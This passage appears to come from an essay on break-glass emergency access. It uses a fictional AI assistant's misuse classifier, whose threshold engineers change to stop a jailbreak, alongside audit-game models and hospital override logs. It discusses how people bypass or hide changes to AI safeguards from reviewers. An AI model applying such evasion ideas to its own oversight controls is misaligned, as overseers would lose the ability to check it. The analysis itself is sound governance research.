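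The reviewers then consider whether to keep the new threshold. At night it makes Tern refuse about 350 more harmless requests an hour, and daytime traffic will be heavier. They find that a threshold of 0.65 still blocks the jailbreak and refuses fewer harmless requests. They send that value through the normal path, and it replaces the emergency setting before the deadline. To make another use of emergency access less likely, they ask the classifier team to train the model on the new attack, and ask the head of operations to consider putting a second person on call.

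If the jailbreak had produced only information that any search engine finds, the reviewers would have restored 0.80 immediately. They might still have concluded that the engineer acted reasonably, because it was hard to establish at 2 a.m. that the information was so widely available. If they had seen from the log that nobody tried to call an approver, they would have had to ask why, even if the new threshold had worked perfectly.

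### The case for relying on review

Some researchers would rely on review much more heavily than this. Dekker, den Hartog and Etalle, in *Audit-based Compliance Control (AC2) for EHR Systems*, propose a design for electronic health records that postpones most access decisions until after the event. The three worked in the Netherlands. Their system operates as follows:

1. The system confirms who the user is and checks only basic permissions.
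2. The user acts and saves evidence, such as a patient's consent, in a secure log.
3. An auditor later finds the action in a separate record, such as a database's list of queries, and asks the user to justify it.
4. The user submits a formal proof, built from the saved evidence, that the hospital's rules allowed the action.
5. Software checks the proof.

In their example, a patient, Alice, arrives at the hospital ill while her own doctor is off duty. Another doctor, Diana, reads and updates her records, and a nurse, Natalie, gives her a medicine on Diana's spoken instruction. Neither has authorization yet. Half an hour later, when Alice feels better, she formally becomes Diana's patient. At the end of the shift, Diana records her instruction to Natalie. If an auditor asks, Diana can then prove that she was entitled to give the instruction by combining a rule that doctors may delegate the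 giving of medicines, a log entry showing that Natalie was a nurse on her shift, and Alice's consent.

The argument for this design is that no rules can anticipate every circumstance. A system that requires permission first will sometimes deny access to a doctor who should have it, and in extreme cases the delay could kill a patient. Hospitals that use preventive controls therefore have to let staff override them, and someone has to review the overrides anyway. Reviewing access afterward also means staff don't have to deal with an expired certificate or a failed network connection while a patient waits.

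Review can also cover things that approval cannot. A system that decides at the moment of access cannot enforce a later duty, such as notifying another doctor within two days, but an auditor can check whether the user did it. Several auditors can examine the same action for different purposes. Reviewers also have to consider only what happened, while an approver has to imagine what might happen, which Microsoft's *Retroactive security (slides)* gives as a reason for judging actions in retrospect. At Tern, an approver at 02:10 would have had to guess how many harmless requests a threshold of 0.60 would block, but by 10:00 the reviewers could count them.

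This argument is strong where delay is dangerous and most users are honest. But Dekker and colleagues support it with an invented scenario and working proof software, and report no trial in a hospital. One difficulty in their example is that if Alice had refused consent afterwards, Diana would have had no proof, but Alice would already have received the medicine. Etalle and Winsborough, in *A posteriori compliance control*, accept that this kind of enforcement works by deterring misuse, and present it as a complement to prevention.

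### Where review falls short

Dekker and colleagues acknowledge that their approach does not prevent misbehaviour, and consider it unsuitable for systems that need very strong guarantees, such as military ones. Povey would rely on later checks only if somebody can reverse the action or compensate for it. In Povey's example, an employee with a deadline arrives early, finds the printer misconfigured and cannot find the administrator. Letting the employee edit the printer's settings is reasonable because the administrator can restore them. Povey would still block dangerous actions outright, and thinks financial systems need stricter controls because of the risk of fraud.

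A threshold appears to meet Povey's condition, since anyone with the old value can restore it, but the effects of changing it may not. Suppose Tern's engineer had raised the threshold to 0.95 at 02:10 to stop false refusals, and this let through 20 dangerous answers an hour. By 10:00, Tern would have given out about 157 of them. The reviewers could restore the old threshold in seconds, but they could not retrieve the answers.

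Some changes are therefore too dangerous to leave to review alone. *Dynamic, Flexible, and Optimistic Access Control* (Peisert and Bishop, 2010) separates core prohibitions, which prevent disaster, from ancillary ones, which make it harder for an attacker to break the core ones. The system always enforces the core prohibitions but can relax the ancillary ones, depending on factors such as the user's history and level of trust. For Tern, a ban on switching the classifier off for everyone might be a core prohibition, while the usual approval requirement for lowering the threshold could be ancillary.

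Reviewers may also never learn of an action that the system did not log, and a person with enough access may be able to alter what it did log. Dekker and colleagues therefore want protected audit trails, reliable timestamps and a secure device that stops users from forging their own evidence. They add that users must not be able to disappear after breaking the rules. An employment contract usually prevents this among staff, but the company may never identify a thief who uses an employee's account.

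Reviewers may also approve changes out of habit. By the time they see an emergency change, it has been running for hours without apparent disaster, so approving it is easier than investigating it. Barrett and colleagues warn that audits can become "rubber stamps" unless the organization's culture supports careful review.

The developers of Chromium, the open-source browser on which Google Chrome is based, once had a formal process, called TBR, for committing code before it was reviewed. Chromium's *Code Reviews* told authors not to use TBR merely because a change was urgent or a reviewer was slow. It told reviewers that they should still review the change, and asked them to "please actually read the changes". In the 2018 discussion *Changing policy for TBR of mechanical changes*, a developer objected to one proposed use of the label because it would suggest that someone had to review the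 code later when nobody intended that.

Chromium stopped letting contributors bypass prior review on 24 March 2021, although several people could still submit code directly in a break-glass situation. Chromium's *Mandatory Code-Review and Native OWNERS* says the change was needed to protect the integrity of the source code. It gives no figures for how many TBR ("to be reviewed") changes went unread, so the episode only suggests that review after submission had become a formality.

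### Lapsing unless someone approves

A company can make neglected reviews less harmful by choosing whether an emergency change stays until someone objects or lapses unless a second person approves it.

American government agencies often work under the first rule. An agency that needs to act quickly can issue an interim final rule, which takes effect without prior public comment, and invite comments afterwards. *Federal Rulemaking* (2026), a report by GAO, the office that audits the government for Congress, examined 116 such rules with large economic effects, issued between January 2013 and January 2025. Agencies invited comments on 115 of them and received some on 109. But agencies had issued no later final rule for 64 of the 116 (55%), so GAO could not tell whether they had dealt with the comments.

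Some of those agencies may have read the comments and seen no reason to change anything, and the newest rules had had less time for a follow-up, so the 55% is not a count of neglected reviews. An earlier report, GAO's *Federal Rulemaking* (2012), gives a clearer sign of neglect. Agencies had asked for comments on 77 major rules, and for 26 of them they had neither responded to the comments nor issued a follow-up rule. One of the 26 had attracted 4,627 comments. When agencies did respond, they often improved the rule. Regulations take far longer to revise than a filter threshold, so these proportions don't predict what would happen at an AI company, but they show that an organization can ask for a later review and leave the original decision in place without completing the review.

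US surveillance law uses the second rule. The U.S. Code's *Issuance of order* lets the Attorney General authorize emergency electronic surveillance for foreign intelligence before a judge approves it. The Attorney General must tell a judge at the time and submit a full application within seven days. If no judge approves the surveillance, it must stop when the government has the information it wanted, when the judge refuses, or after seven days, whichever comes first. The government then generally cannot use the information it gathered as evidence in court or other official proceedings. It can still use information about Americans without their consent if the Attorney General approves and the information points to a threat of death or serious injury.

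The lapse gives the government a reason to seek approval promptly, and the ban on using the information removes much of the benefit of skipping approval. Tern could copy both parts. An emergency setting would expire automatically, and if an engineer opened users' conversations without good reason, the company would forbid any further use of what the engineer saw.

Suppose Tern's engineers make 20 emergency changes a year and reviewers forget to review a quarter of them. If changes stay in place by default, five unreviewed settings accumulate every year, and any of them could be a weakened safeguard. If changes expire after 12 hours, the forgotten ones don't accumulate.

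However, an automatic reversion can bring back an outage or loosen a safeguard without anyone deciding to. If the reviewers at Tern had forgotten the lowered threshold, it would have risen back to 0.80 at 14:10 and let the jailbreak through again. Chromium had a related problem with reverts, which restore an earlier version of the code. A bot can exempt a clean revert from ordinary review, but it cannot give the separate approval required from the code's owners. Otherwise anyone able to create a revert could quietly remove a security fix.

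Tern might therefore let loosening changes expire automatically but keep tightening changes in force until a reviewer decides. A forgotten tightening could block harmless requests for weeks, so the system could call a manager at 14:10 and keep calling until someone takes responsibility. When a change expires, the system should restore the last approved value, which may not be the value just before that change if an engineer has made two emergency changes in a row. The engineer who made a change should not be able to extend it alone, because repeated 12-hour extensions could keep an unreviewed setting in place indefinitely.

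## Why emergency access becomes routine

Automatic expiry limits the damage when reviewers forget a change, but it does not stop engineers from making more emergency changes. Emergency access becomes routine when people use it for ordinary, foreseeable work. This can happen without dishonesty, because the emergency path may be the easiest or only way to do a legitimate job.

### Roles, delays and missing tools

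A normal role may lack permissions that people need for everyday tasks. For *Information Risk in Financial Institutions* (2007), Sinclair, Smith and colleagues visited several banks, and some of them spent three weeks with an investment bank's security group. The bank was finishing a review of who could use the applications covered by a US law on financial reporting. Employees gave up permissions they thought they did not need, and managers then checked the rest. Most employees lost 30–50% of their permissions, and many lost some that they used. Some had not recognized a permission from its description, and others did not know that one application depended on another. Jobs also changed faster than anyone could update the permissions. One group of 3,000 people had 1,000 changes to its structure in a few months.

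The study does not report that these employees turned to emergency access. But if a company has a break-glass path, it is an obvious way for an engineer who loses a necessary permission to keep working. Suppose a similar review at Tern removes the permission to update the current facts in the system prompt because nobody recognized the permission's name. An engineer would then use emergency access every week, because that is how often those facts need correcting.

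Slow approval has the same effect even when the roles are right. Tern's normal path takes about 40 minutes, and a queue can make it much longer. If reviewers can handle 50 changes a day and engineers submit 55, the backlog grows by five a day and reaches 50 after ten working days, so a new change waits an extra day. Engineers will be tempted to declare an emergency if it lets them make the same change in two minutes.

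Sometimes the normal tools cannot do the job. Barrett and colleagues warn that if a company does not give people an adequate place to run tests, they will test in production and get around its controls. Improvised methods can also outlast the problem that prompted them. *Compliance and initiative*, a study of a unit that makes radioactive medicines, describes how workers dealt with leaks and other unforeseen problems by devising their own measures, such as making grooves in vials. These measures became part of their daily routine.

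### How success becomes a precedent

Most needless changes probably do no visible harm, which makes the next one easier to justify. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called a related process the "normalization of deviance", an idea she developed to explain the loss of the space shuttle Challenger and its crew of seven in 1986.

People often use the phrase to mean that employees break rules, get away with it and stop caring. Vaughan (2004), in *Theorizing disaster*, describes something different. She had expected to find misconduct, but after more than a year of research she discovered that the supposed violations had followed NASA's rules. The process worked like this:

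1. After a flight, engineers found that hot gas had damaged the O-rings, the rubber seals in the joints of the booster rockets.
2. They treated the damage as a sign of possible danger and analysed it.
3. They concluded that the risk was acceptable.
4. The next mission succeeded, and their decision became a precedent for flying with similar damage.

As the sequence repeated, engineers and managers together accepted more and more damage. The physicist Richard Feynman, who sat on the commission that investigated the accident, compared this to Russian roulette. Vaughan disagrees, because the engineers' own analysis and the run of successful flights had convinced them the shuttle was safe to fly.

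NASA fully documented its exceptions. In 1985, after a flight with extensive O-ring damage, managers placed a "launch constraint" on the boosters. The commission that investigated the Challenger accident thought this should have stopped further flights, but under NASA's rules it only required an extra review. The booster project's manager waived the constraint before each flight until the accident. Each signed waiver recorded the completed review.

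Break-glass access can become routine even if the company records and reviews every use. Suppose an engineer uses the emergency path to edit the system prompt an hour before a product launch. Nothing goes wrong, and the reviewers approve the edit. The next month, another engineer cites that decision to justify another one. After a year, emergency edits before launches are normal practice, and each one has a signed review.

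Precedents can also make objections less likely to succeed. On the eve of the Challenger launch, engineers advised against flying below 53°F. They did not have enough data to persuade NASA's managers, according to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, and the shuttle launched at 36°F. Vaughan found a similar gradual slide before the loss of the shuttle Columbia in 2003. A few days after the accident, the shuttle programme's manager held up a piece of foam like the one that had hit the wing and doubted that it was the cause, saying "We were comfortable with it."

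Vaughan's evidence comes from one agency, so it shows how the process can work but not how common it is. Researchers have since applied the idea to hospitals. *Adverse Moral Selection* summarizes work by Banja, who found that serious departures from medical standards can persist for years, typically because of pressure to perform and rarely because of malice. In *What counts as a voiceable concern in decisions about speaking out*, an interview study of hospital staff, one participant described a clinician who, on first arriving, had found the process for obtaining blood oddly loose. The clinician said that people accept it after a while.

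### Reviewers with too much to read

The more often a team uses emergency access, the more work it creates for the people who are supposed to question it. At the bank that Sinclair and colleagues studied, each user had hundreds of permissions, and a supervisor might have to check thousands of them, many with unclear descriptions. NASA dealt with the volume by summarizing. Its pre-launch reviews began with thick packages of charts and day-long arguments, but by the top level they had shrunk to two pages and ten minutes, and Vaughan notes that the contradictory data had disappeared.

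Reviewers of emergency changes can also start to rubber-stamp them. A reviewer with a day to examine two uses can reproduce the problem and question the engineer, but with 40 uses to examine in that day, they can do little more than check that each has an incident number. Barrett and colleagues, who warn about rubber stamps, also warn that break-glass use can become "an everyday occurrence" and lose its sense of urgency.

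### Escalation with audits and incentives

Economists have studied whether a company can let people grant themselves extra access without losing control of it. Zhao and Johnson (2010), in *Managing Information Access in Data-Rich Enterprises with Escalation and Incentives*, model this as a game between a firm and its employees. The firm wants profit, and the employees follow their own interests. The game runs as follows:

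1. The firm gives each employee a basic level of access and sets its policy on audits, penalties and rewards.
2. An employee who wants more access decides whether to escalate, which means taking the extra access without prior approval.
3. The firm later audits escalations and penalizes employees who abused the privilege.

If the firm sets the incentives well, employees escalate only when the firm gains from it. Zhao and Johnson conclude that such a policy can control both over-entitlement, where people have more access than they need, and under-entitlement, where they have too little. The firm can keep basic access fairly narrow because it doesn't have to predict every task in advance.

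Johnson argues that the usual alternative, giving everyone the minimum access their job requires, is "broken everywhere". Tuck School of Business' *A Longer Leash* supports this with a 2008 study of an investment bank where 50–90% of employees had too much access. The basis for that range is unclear. Sinclair and colleagues, including Johnson, had given the same range a year earlier, but it came from examples people had told them about, each concerning the users of a particular data store.

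The model is a mathematical argument, and its result depends on auditors being able to recognize abuse. It covers access to information, not changes to settings. Zhao and Johnson advise against using escalation for a firm's most sensitive information. By the same reasoning, Tern might let engineers escalate to correct a fact in the system prompt, but not to switch off the misuse classifier.

### Choosing what to audit

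A company that cannot audit everything has to choose what to audit. *Audit Games* (Blocki, Christin and colleagues, 2013) models this choice together with the choice of punishment. It cites a 2008 model by Zhao and Johnson that dealt specifically with break-glass access but required particular assumptions about what each side gains and loses. The *Audit Games* model works for any gains and losses.

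The players are a defender, such as a hospital, and an adversary, such as an employee who might misuse patient records. There are several targets, and the defender can audit only one. It sets the probability *p* of auditing each target and a punishment *x* between 0 and 1. The adversary learns this policy and then picks the most rewarding target. If the adversary gains *H* from a target that nobody audits and *G* from one that somebody does, the expected payoff is:

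*p*(*G* − *x*) + (1 − *p*)*H*

Punishment also lowers the defender's payoff by *ax*, whether or not the defender catches anyone, because harsh penalties create a fearful workplace and may reduce productivity.

Suppose Tern's reviewers can check changes to either the threshold or the system prompt each week, but not both. A dishonest engineer would gain 0.6 from misusing the threshold and 0.4 from misusing the prompt, or nothing if the reviewers check that setting. Without punishment, the reviewers do best to check the threshold 60% of the time, but the engineer still expects to gain 0.24 from either setting. With a punishment of 0.5, they can check the threshold 55% of the time and the prompt 45%. The engineer's expected payoff is then:

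- threshold: 0.55 × (0 − 0.5) + 0.45 × 0.6 = −0.005
- prompt: 0.45 × (0 − 0.5) + 0.55 × 0.4 = −0.005

The engineer now loses slightly by misusing either one. The smallest punishment that deters both is about 0.49, so in this example anything harsher adds a burden without preventing more misuse.

Real cases have many more targets, and the best punishment and the best audit probabilities depend on each other. The main result of *Audit Games* is an efficient algorithm for finding a policy as close to the best one as the user wants. A follow-up by the same researchers, *Audit Games with Multiple Defender Resources* (2014), allows a different punishment for each target and several auditors who can each check only some targets, such as managers who review only their own staff.

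In the original model, an audit always detects a violation. Reviewers of emergency changes can miss one, because a needless change may come with a plausible reason. Theorists have not fully solved this problem. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (2026) derives efficient audit policies for a related setting but leaves noisy or partial verification to future work.

### When needless use pays

A simpler model shows how overloaded reviewers can turn occasional needless use into a habit. Let *b* be the convenience an engineer gains from skipping normal approval, *p* the chance that somebody reviews the use, *q* the chance that the review detects it was needless, and *F* the penalty. The expected penalty is *p* × *q* × *F*, so needless use pays when:

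*b* > *p* × *q* × *F*

Suppose a company much larger than Tern can review 10 emergency uses a week, chosen at random. Let *q* = 0.8, *F* = 50 and *b* = 5. If engineers use the emergency path *N* times a week and *N* is at least 10, then *p* = 10/*N*, and the expected penalty is (10/*N*) × 0.8 × 50 = 400/*N*. The expected penalty equals *b* when *N* is 80.

| Emergency uses a week | Chance of review | Expected penalty | Does needless use pay? |
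|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100% | 40 | No |
| 40 | 25% | 10 | No |
| 80 | 12.5% | 5 | Break-even |
| 100 | 10% | 4 | Yes |
| 160 | 6.25% | 2.5 | Yes |

Above 80 uses a week, the expected penalty no longer deters needless uses, and each additional use makes any given use less likely to be reviewed. A temporary surge can therefore have a lasting effect. Suppose a month of outages pushes the total past 80, and engineers start making needless changes. When the outages end, 30 justified uses and 60 needless ones remain each week. With 90 uses, the expected penalty is only about 4.4, so the needless ones continue. The company would have to review at least 12 uses a week to deter them again.

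If *R* is the number of reviews a week, the break-even point is *R* × *q* × *F* ÷ *b*. Doubling the number of reviews or halving *b* raises it from 80 to 160, while perfect reviewers would raise it only to 100. The company can halve *b* by making normal approval faster or less tedious, without punishing anyone more.

In practice there would be no sharp threshold at 80 uses a week, because engineers differ. Someone who gains 10 from skipping approval has a reason to skip it once there are more than 40 uses a week. The model also treats every engineer as acting only for personal gain, although many would follow the rule even if nobody checked.

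### Whether penalties backfire

An engineer who fears punishment may hesitate in a real emergency, because reviewers sometimes fault justified uses of emergency access and most of the harm from an outage falls on users. Suppose reviewers check every use, wrongly fault 5% of the justified ones, and impose a penalty of 50. The engineer's expected penalty for a justified use is then 0.05 × 50 = 2.5. An engineer who personally gains only 2 from ending the outage quickly would rather wait for a colleague.

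The company can reduce this problem by reviewing more uses and lowering the penalty. If it reviews every use, a penalty of 10 still deters needless use, because the expected penalty is 0.8 × 10 = 8, which is more than 5. The expected penalty for a justified use falls to 0.5, so the engineer acts. Rewarding well-judged emergency work would also help. Reviewing every use works only while reviewers can keep up, so a company whose engineers already use emergency access 100 times a week has to reduce that number first.

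Formal penalties may also matter less than the model assumes. *The effects of multilevel sanctions on information security violations* reports an experiment in which people's disapproval of their own behaviour and their workgroup's disapproval both deterred security violations. After accounting for these, the researchers found no significant effect from the organization's sanctions. This supports discussing emergency uses at team meetings. It also suggests another reason why routine use is hard to reverse. When most of a team uses the emergency path for convenience, colleagues stop disapproving, and *F* falls along with *p*.

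*Tactics for Internal Compliance* (2020), a review of earlier research, is more favourable to formal incentives, provided managers apply them consistently. Employees are more likely to comply when they think the procedure is fair, and written guidelines help prevent arbitrary treatment. However, security officers often have no authority over the people whose behaviour they oversee, so they may find rewards easier to use than punishments. The review also suggests making examples of serious offenders.

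Visible punishment may lead people to hide what they do. In the hospital interviews, fear of the consequences was one reason staff did not raise concerns. At an AI company, a frightened engineer could invent a more urgent reason, open an incident just to cite it, or change the setting by hand and leave no emergency record. *Audit Evasion* (2024) models a similar problem, in which the audited party can work to make audits less effective. Suppose the company doubles the penalty from 50 to 100, and engineers respond by hiding their reasons, so that *q*, the chance that a review identifies a needless use, falls from 0.8 to 0.3. The average penalty for a reviewed needless use then falls from 40 to 30, so the harsher penalty deters less.

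Treating first mistakes differently from repeated ones can limit concealment. *Moving Fast and Breaking Things* (2019) proposes this for companies that suffer data breaches. A company would pay no fine for a failure that written best practices did not cover, but someone would have to update those practices. Violating an existing practice would bring a fine, which would double with each further violation.

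The proposal concerns fines for companies, but Tern could adapt it for engineers. If an engineer honestly records a needless use of emergency access that the rules did not clearly forbid, the reviewers would clarify the rules and impose no penalty. Repeating the mistake would have consequences, and falsifying the record would have much more serious ones. Some engineers would take advantage of the leniency toward first mistakes, but the company would at least know about those mistakes.

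### Measuring routine use

A single count of emergency uses cannot distinguish a bad month from a bad habit. Five measures together give a better picture:

- Share of all changes: emergency uses divided by all production configuration changes in the same period.
- Share tied to a real incident: the proportion of emergency uses that responded to an incident that had begun before the change and that an automatic alert or a reviewer had confirmed.
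- Repeated reasons: the proportion of uses that give the same reason as an earlier one.
- Concentration: the proportion of uses by the few people who use the path most, compared with their share of on-call shifts.
- Reviews finished on time: the proportion of uses that someone reviewed before the deadline, with overdue reviews counted as failures.

The table compares two invented services over the same period.

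| Measure | Service A | Service B |
|---|---|---|
| All configuration changes | 400 | 400 |
| Emergency uses | 12 | 60 |
| Share of all changes | 3% | 15% |
| Uses tied to an incident | 11 | 18 |
| Share tied to an incident | 92% | 30% |
| Uses not tied to an incident | 1 | 42 |

Confirmed incidents account for only seven of Service B's 48 extra emergency uses, though those seven may mean that B is less reliable. The other 41 had no confirmed incident behind them, which suggests routine use. If B's engineers made all 42 of their unexplained changes through the normal path, emergency uses would fall to 18, or 4.5% of changes.

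The reasons for emergency access and the people who used it help explain why it was used 42 times. Suppose 30 of those uses were to update the current facts in a system prompt, and two engineers made 25 of those updates. The repeated reason suggests a missing permission or tool. Updating facts may simply be those two engineers' job, so giving them an approved way to do it would help more than disciplining them. But if each use had a different reason and the uses came from everyone on the team, slow approval would be a more likely cause.

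Percentages can mislead when the numbers are small. One more unexplained use at A would reduce its share tied to incidents from 92% to 85%. The share of changes made through emergency access also depends on how engineers divide their work. If the team at B split its edits into smaller pieces and recorded 800 changes, the same 60 emergency uses would fall from 15% to 7.5% of the total. A company should look at the counts as well as the percentages.

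### Drills and hidden use

A careful team can appear to misuse emergency access if the system records its drills as emergency uses. Suppose the engineers at service A practise the emergency procedure 12 times. Service A then has 24 emergency uses among 412 changes, and the share of those uses tied to an incident drops from 92% to 46%. The company should count drills separately, but only if someone scheduled them beforehand. Otherwise an engineer could make a needless change and then label it a drill.

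Unrecorded use distorts the figures in the other direction. If engineers at A had also made 20 changes by hand without recording them, there would really be 32 bypasses among 420 changes, or about 8%, and only 34% of the bypasses would be linked to a confirmed incident. Audits of the emergency log would miss all 20. To find them, the company would have to compare the live settings with the last recorded values often enough to catch a change that someone later reversed.

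People may not think some of their unrecorded workarounds are worth reporting. *Compliance and initiative* argues that audits can miss the difference between how people work and how the organization imagines they do, especially once a deviation has become normal. A reviewer who watches a team make a few ordinary changes may learn things that aren't in the log.

The count can also fall because the company has loosened its normal controls. If managers at B gave all its engineers permanent permission to edit settings alone, emergency uses would drop almost to zero, and every measure based on them would improve. The engineers would make the same unreviewed changes as before, without having to declare an emergency. A company that tracks emergency use therefore also has to track how many people have this permanent permission.

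## Records from hospitals, IT departments and government

Hospitals are a good place to measure how often people override normal access rules, because their record systems log who opens which patient's file. The results depend heavily on what a hospital treats as an override. Some counts cover only declared emergencies, while others include every time someone had to give a reason before reading a file.

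### Two kinds of exception in Norway

Norwegian hospitals mostly grant access to electronic patient records by role and department. But patients often move between departments as doctors revise a diagnosis, and staff may need a record after the patient has gone home. Hystad's (2014) master's thesis, *Tilgangsstyring av elektronisk pasientjournal*, explains that hospitals therefore let staff override the normal rules in two ways.

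The general exception is for legitimate work that was not foreseen when the rules were written. The user picks a reason from a list, and the record opens. Emergency access is for real emergencies and usually takes more effort. The user may have to give a reason, retype a password and repeat the procedure for each part of the record, and the access expires after a set time. Under Norway's security code for the health sector, hospitals are to follow up every emergency use as a deviation from normal practice. Only emergency access is strictly break-glass access. The general exception is closer to the escalation that Zhao and Johnson modelled, in which employees take extra access first and may have to justify it later.

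Røstad and Edsberg (2006), in *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems*, examined the access logs of a hospital system that relied heavily on exceptions. They found that staff used them too often and too widely for them to count as exceptions. Auditing for misuse was infeasible because the log was huge and many of the reasons recorded in it were standard choices or uninformative. The informative reasons still helped identify needs that the normal rules could cover.

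Røstad later studied eight hospitals in central Norway over one month. According to Hystad, staff there used the general exception 54,096 times (17% of all record views) and emergency access 67 times (0.07%). These figures are inconsistent, because if 54,096 were 17% of all views, the total would be about 318,000, and 67 would be only 0.02% of it.

The figures 54,096 and 67 are probably numbers of patients. *Artificial Intelligence–Based Framework for Analyzing Health Care Staff Security Practice* (Yeng, Nweke and colleagues, 2021) gives rounded Norwegian figures that seem to describe the same data. Staff used exceptions to open the records of about half of 100,000 patients, and about 45% of users did so. Out of 100,000 patients, 54,096 is 54% and 67 is 0.07%, which matches Hystad's percentage for emergency access. If these are patient counts, the number of uses would be higher, because staff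 can open the same patient's record many times. The 17% may still be correct as a share of views.

Engum (2008), whom Hystad also cites, found a similar share at Rikshospitalet, a large hospital in Oslo, where staff used the general exception for about 15% of the documents they opened. A third of the heaviest users did not consciously choose a reason from the list. Of the 17 frequent users interviewed, about half called the exception irritating and the other half said you get used to it.

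Much of this work was foreseeable. After studying the logs, Røstad recommended adding six standard reasons to the list, including referrals and requests from patients, relatives or insurers. Another covered patients who were on the ward but had not been registered correctly, so the system refused access to the staff treating them.

By 2013, DIPS, a record system that many Norwegian hospitals use, offered equivalents of four of the six reasons. Users whom Hystad surveyed still ranked the shortage of suitable reasons as their second-biggest problem with access, after the system giving them too little access automatically. Adding a reason to the list makes the log more informative, but the user still has to go through the exception every time.

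### A hospital where emergency use stayed rare

Hystad also obtained logs for August and September 2013 from Sørlandet, a hospital trust in southern Norway. Its record system had 6,576 users, who used exceptions 33,577 times in that period. Only 180 of those uses were emergency access.

| Reason the user chose | Uses | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Internal control or quality assurance | 10,031 | 29.9% |
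| Inquiry from a clinician treating the patient | 6,733 | 20.1% |
| Follow-up work | 4,844 | 14.4% |
| Documents for public bodies, lawyers or insurers | 4,375 | 13.0% |
| Inquiry from the patient | 3,091 | 9.2% |
| Seven other non-emergency reasons | 4,323 | 12.9% |
| Emergency access | 180 | 0.5% |

Two groups of office staff made about half of all the uses over the two months. The 588 secretaries averaged 19.9 uses each, and 115 people with the administrative title *konsulent* averaged 43. Senior doctors and doctors in specialist training averaged between seven and eight each, and made about 16% of the total.

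Staff used emergency access about three times a day and the general exception almost 550 times a day. This is probably partly because the general exception was an easier way in for people doing ordinary work. The code's requirement to follow up each use of emergency access may also have discouraged people from choosing it, although Hystad does not test either explanation.

The count of 180 may be too low, because a doctor in a real emergency could have chosen another reason from the list. The trust had also given staff broader permissions than it had planned when it introduced a new access system in 2012, partly because staff found the exceptions cumbersome. Some reading that would otherwise have needed an exception therefore no longer appeared in the count.

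The company behind Tern, the fictional assistant, could separate its access paths in the same way. Engineers could get quick approval from any colleague to correct a fact in the system prompt, and use the emergency path only for outages and attacks. Emergency use would probably fall, but the company would have to watch the quick path too. A manager at Sørlandet who looked only at emergency access would have seen three uses a day and missed more than 99% of the exceptions.

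### A warning screen in Porto

A Portuguese law of 2005 restricts genetic information to health professionals whose speciality deals directly with genetics. At the São João hospital in Porto, the ethics commission and the board drew up a list of people who could open genetic reports. Everyone else had to break the glass, a feature the hospital introduced in May 2009. It worked as follows:

1. Someone who is not on the list tries to open a genetic report.
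2. A window explains the law, the override procedure and the possible consequences.
3. The user either gives up or states a reason. The choices are that they belong or should belong on the list, that they urgently need the report, or a reason in their own words.
4. If the user continues, the report opens and the system logs the access.

*Log analysis of human computer interactions regarding Break The Glass accesses* (Ferreira, Farinha and colleagues, 2013) compares the logs from before and after the change. The monthly figures below are calculated from the paper's totals.

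| | November 2007 to April 2009 (no warning) | May 2009 to December 2012 (warning) |
|---|---|---|
| Genetic reports stored | 2,875 | 7,774 |
| Attempts by people not on the list | 842 | 5,608 |
| Attempts that went ahead | 842 | 3,071 |
| Attempts abandoned | 0 | 2,537 |
| Reports opened by people on the list | 159 | 567 |
| Monthly openings by people not on the list | 46.8 | 69.8 |
| Monthly openings by people on the list | 8.8 | 12.9 |

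After the change, people abandoned 45% of the attempts that triggered a warning. Ferreira and colleagues count these as accesses that the hospital prevented, but the rest of the data casts doubt on such a large effect from a single screen.

Attempts per month rose from about 47 to 127, but the number of stored reports nearly tripled as well, so the rise isn't evidence that people became more careless. People on the list never saw the warning, which makes them a rough comparison group. Their monthly openings rose by 46%, and those of the other users rose by 49%. If the warning had really turned away almost half of the other users, their openings should have grown much less than those of people on the list, or fallen.

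In 93% of abandoned attempts, the user closed the browser instead of pressing the button to decline to see the report. Ferreira and colleagues suspect that some users took the warning for a fault and tried again until they saw that they had to accept it. The three people who used the override most completed 394 attempts and abandoned 268. Many of the abandoned attempts may therefore have been first tries by people who came back. The comparison is only suggestive, because few people on the list opened reports and the hospital may have changed who was on it.

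Breaking the glass was also the main way to read a genetic report. People who were not on the list accounted for 84% of openings before the change and 84% after it. Their reasons help to explain why:

- In 1,229 cases (40%), they chose urgency, with no further detail.
- In 834 cases (27%), they chose the statement that they belonged or should belong on the list.
- In 1,008 cases (33%), they wrote their own reason. About half of these users said that they were the patient's doctor and had ordered the test.

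A doctor who orders a genetic test will want to read the result, so the hospital could have foreseen hundreds of these uses. "Urgency" is harder to interpret, because it might mean a patient in danger or a doctor with a full waiting room, and the hospital had no incident number or measurement to check it against. It is therefore impossible to tell from the Porto log how many emergency uses were tied to a real incident.

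The three heaviest users made 13% of the overrides, and each relied mainly on one reason. One chose urgency for 134 of 137 overrides. Another said for all 131 of theirs that they belonged or should belong on the list. The third wrote 124 times that they had ordered the test. These habits hardly changed in almost four years. A reviewer could have settled the second user's case within weeks by adding them to the list or telling them to stop.

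Ferreira and colleagues do not know whether anyone was checking the reasons and, if so, who did so, when and how. They propose interviews and group discussions with staff to find out whether the list matched the work, and stress that the aim should not be to punish anyone.

### Typing anything to get in

Hospital Italiano, a 750-bed teaching hospital in Buenos Aires, used to let anyone with a valid login open any patient's record. In July 2013 it introduced rules about who could do so without giving a reason. Specialists could if they had seen the patient in the past 180 days or had an appointment scheduled. Nurses on the patient's ward and all pharmacists could too. Anyone else saw a window with a prompt to choose a reason from a list or write their own.

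*Validating the Access to an Electronic Health Record* (Noer Alassia, Benítez and colleagues, 2015) analysed the first year of logs, which contained 20,540,708 accesses. The rules covered 85% of them, and users had to give a reason for the other 15%, or about three million. This was not an emergency path, since users did not have to declare an emergency and the window let them in whatever they chose. But the log shows how people respond when they must fill in a form before continuing their work.

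Users wrote their own reason about 1.06 million times. In 52% of these cases, the text was nonsense or an abbreviation that the researchers could not interpret with confidence. Most of the rest came from three groups of ordinary tasks that the rules had missed:

- nutrition staff looking up patients (19%)
- referrals (12%)
- billing (12%)

Those three tasks alone produced about 460,000 entries in a year. The hospital had based its rules on interviews with staff but overlooked these tasks. The log showed the gaps, and the researchers planned to add the tasks to the rules.

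The share of users who wrote their own reason fell markedly in the second half of the year. Noer Alassia and colleagues think that people had found a faster option, since choosing "patient under my care" took only two clicks. New trainees also start in June or July, which may have raised the number of written reasons in the first half. The researchers could not check whether any stated reason was true, and they warn that results from a single hospital may not apply elsewhere.

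They planned to tighten the rules and keep a "blue light button" for emergencies, which would send an automatic email as part of an audit. Their experience suggests that an AI company should be wary of a required text box, because an engineer who uses the emergency path every day will probably type "fix" or paste in yesterday's reason, even if one who uses it twice a year may write a careful explanation.

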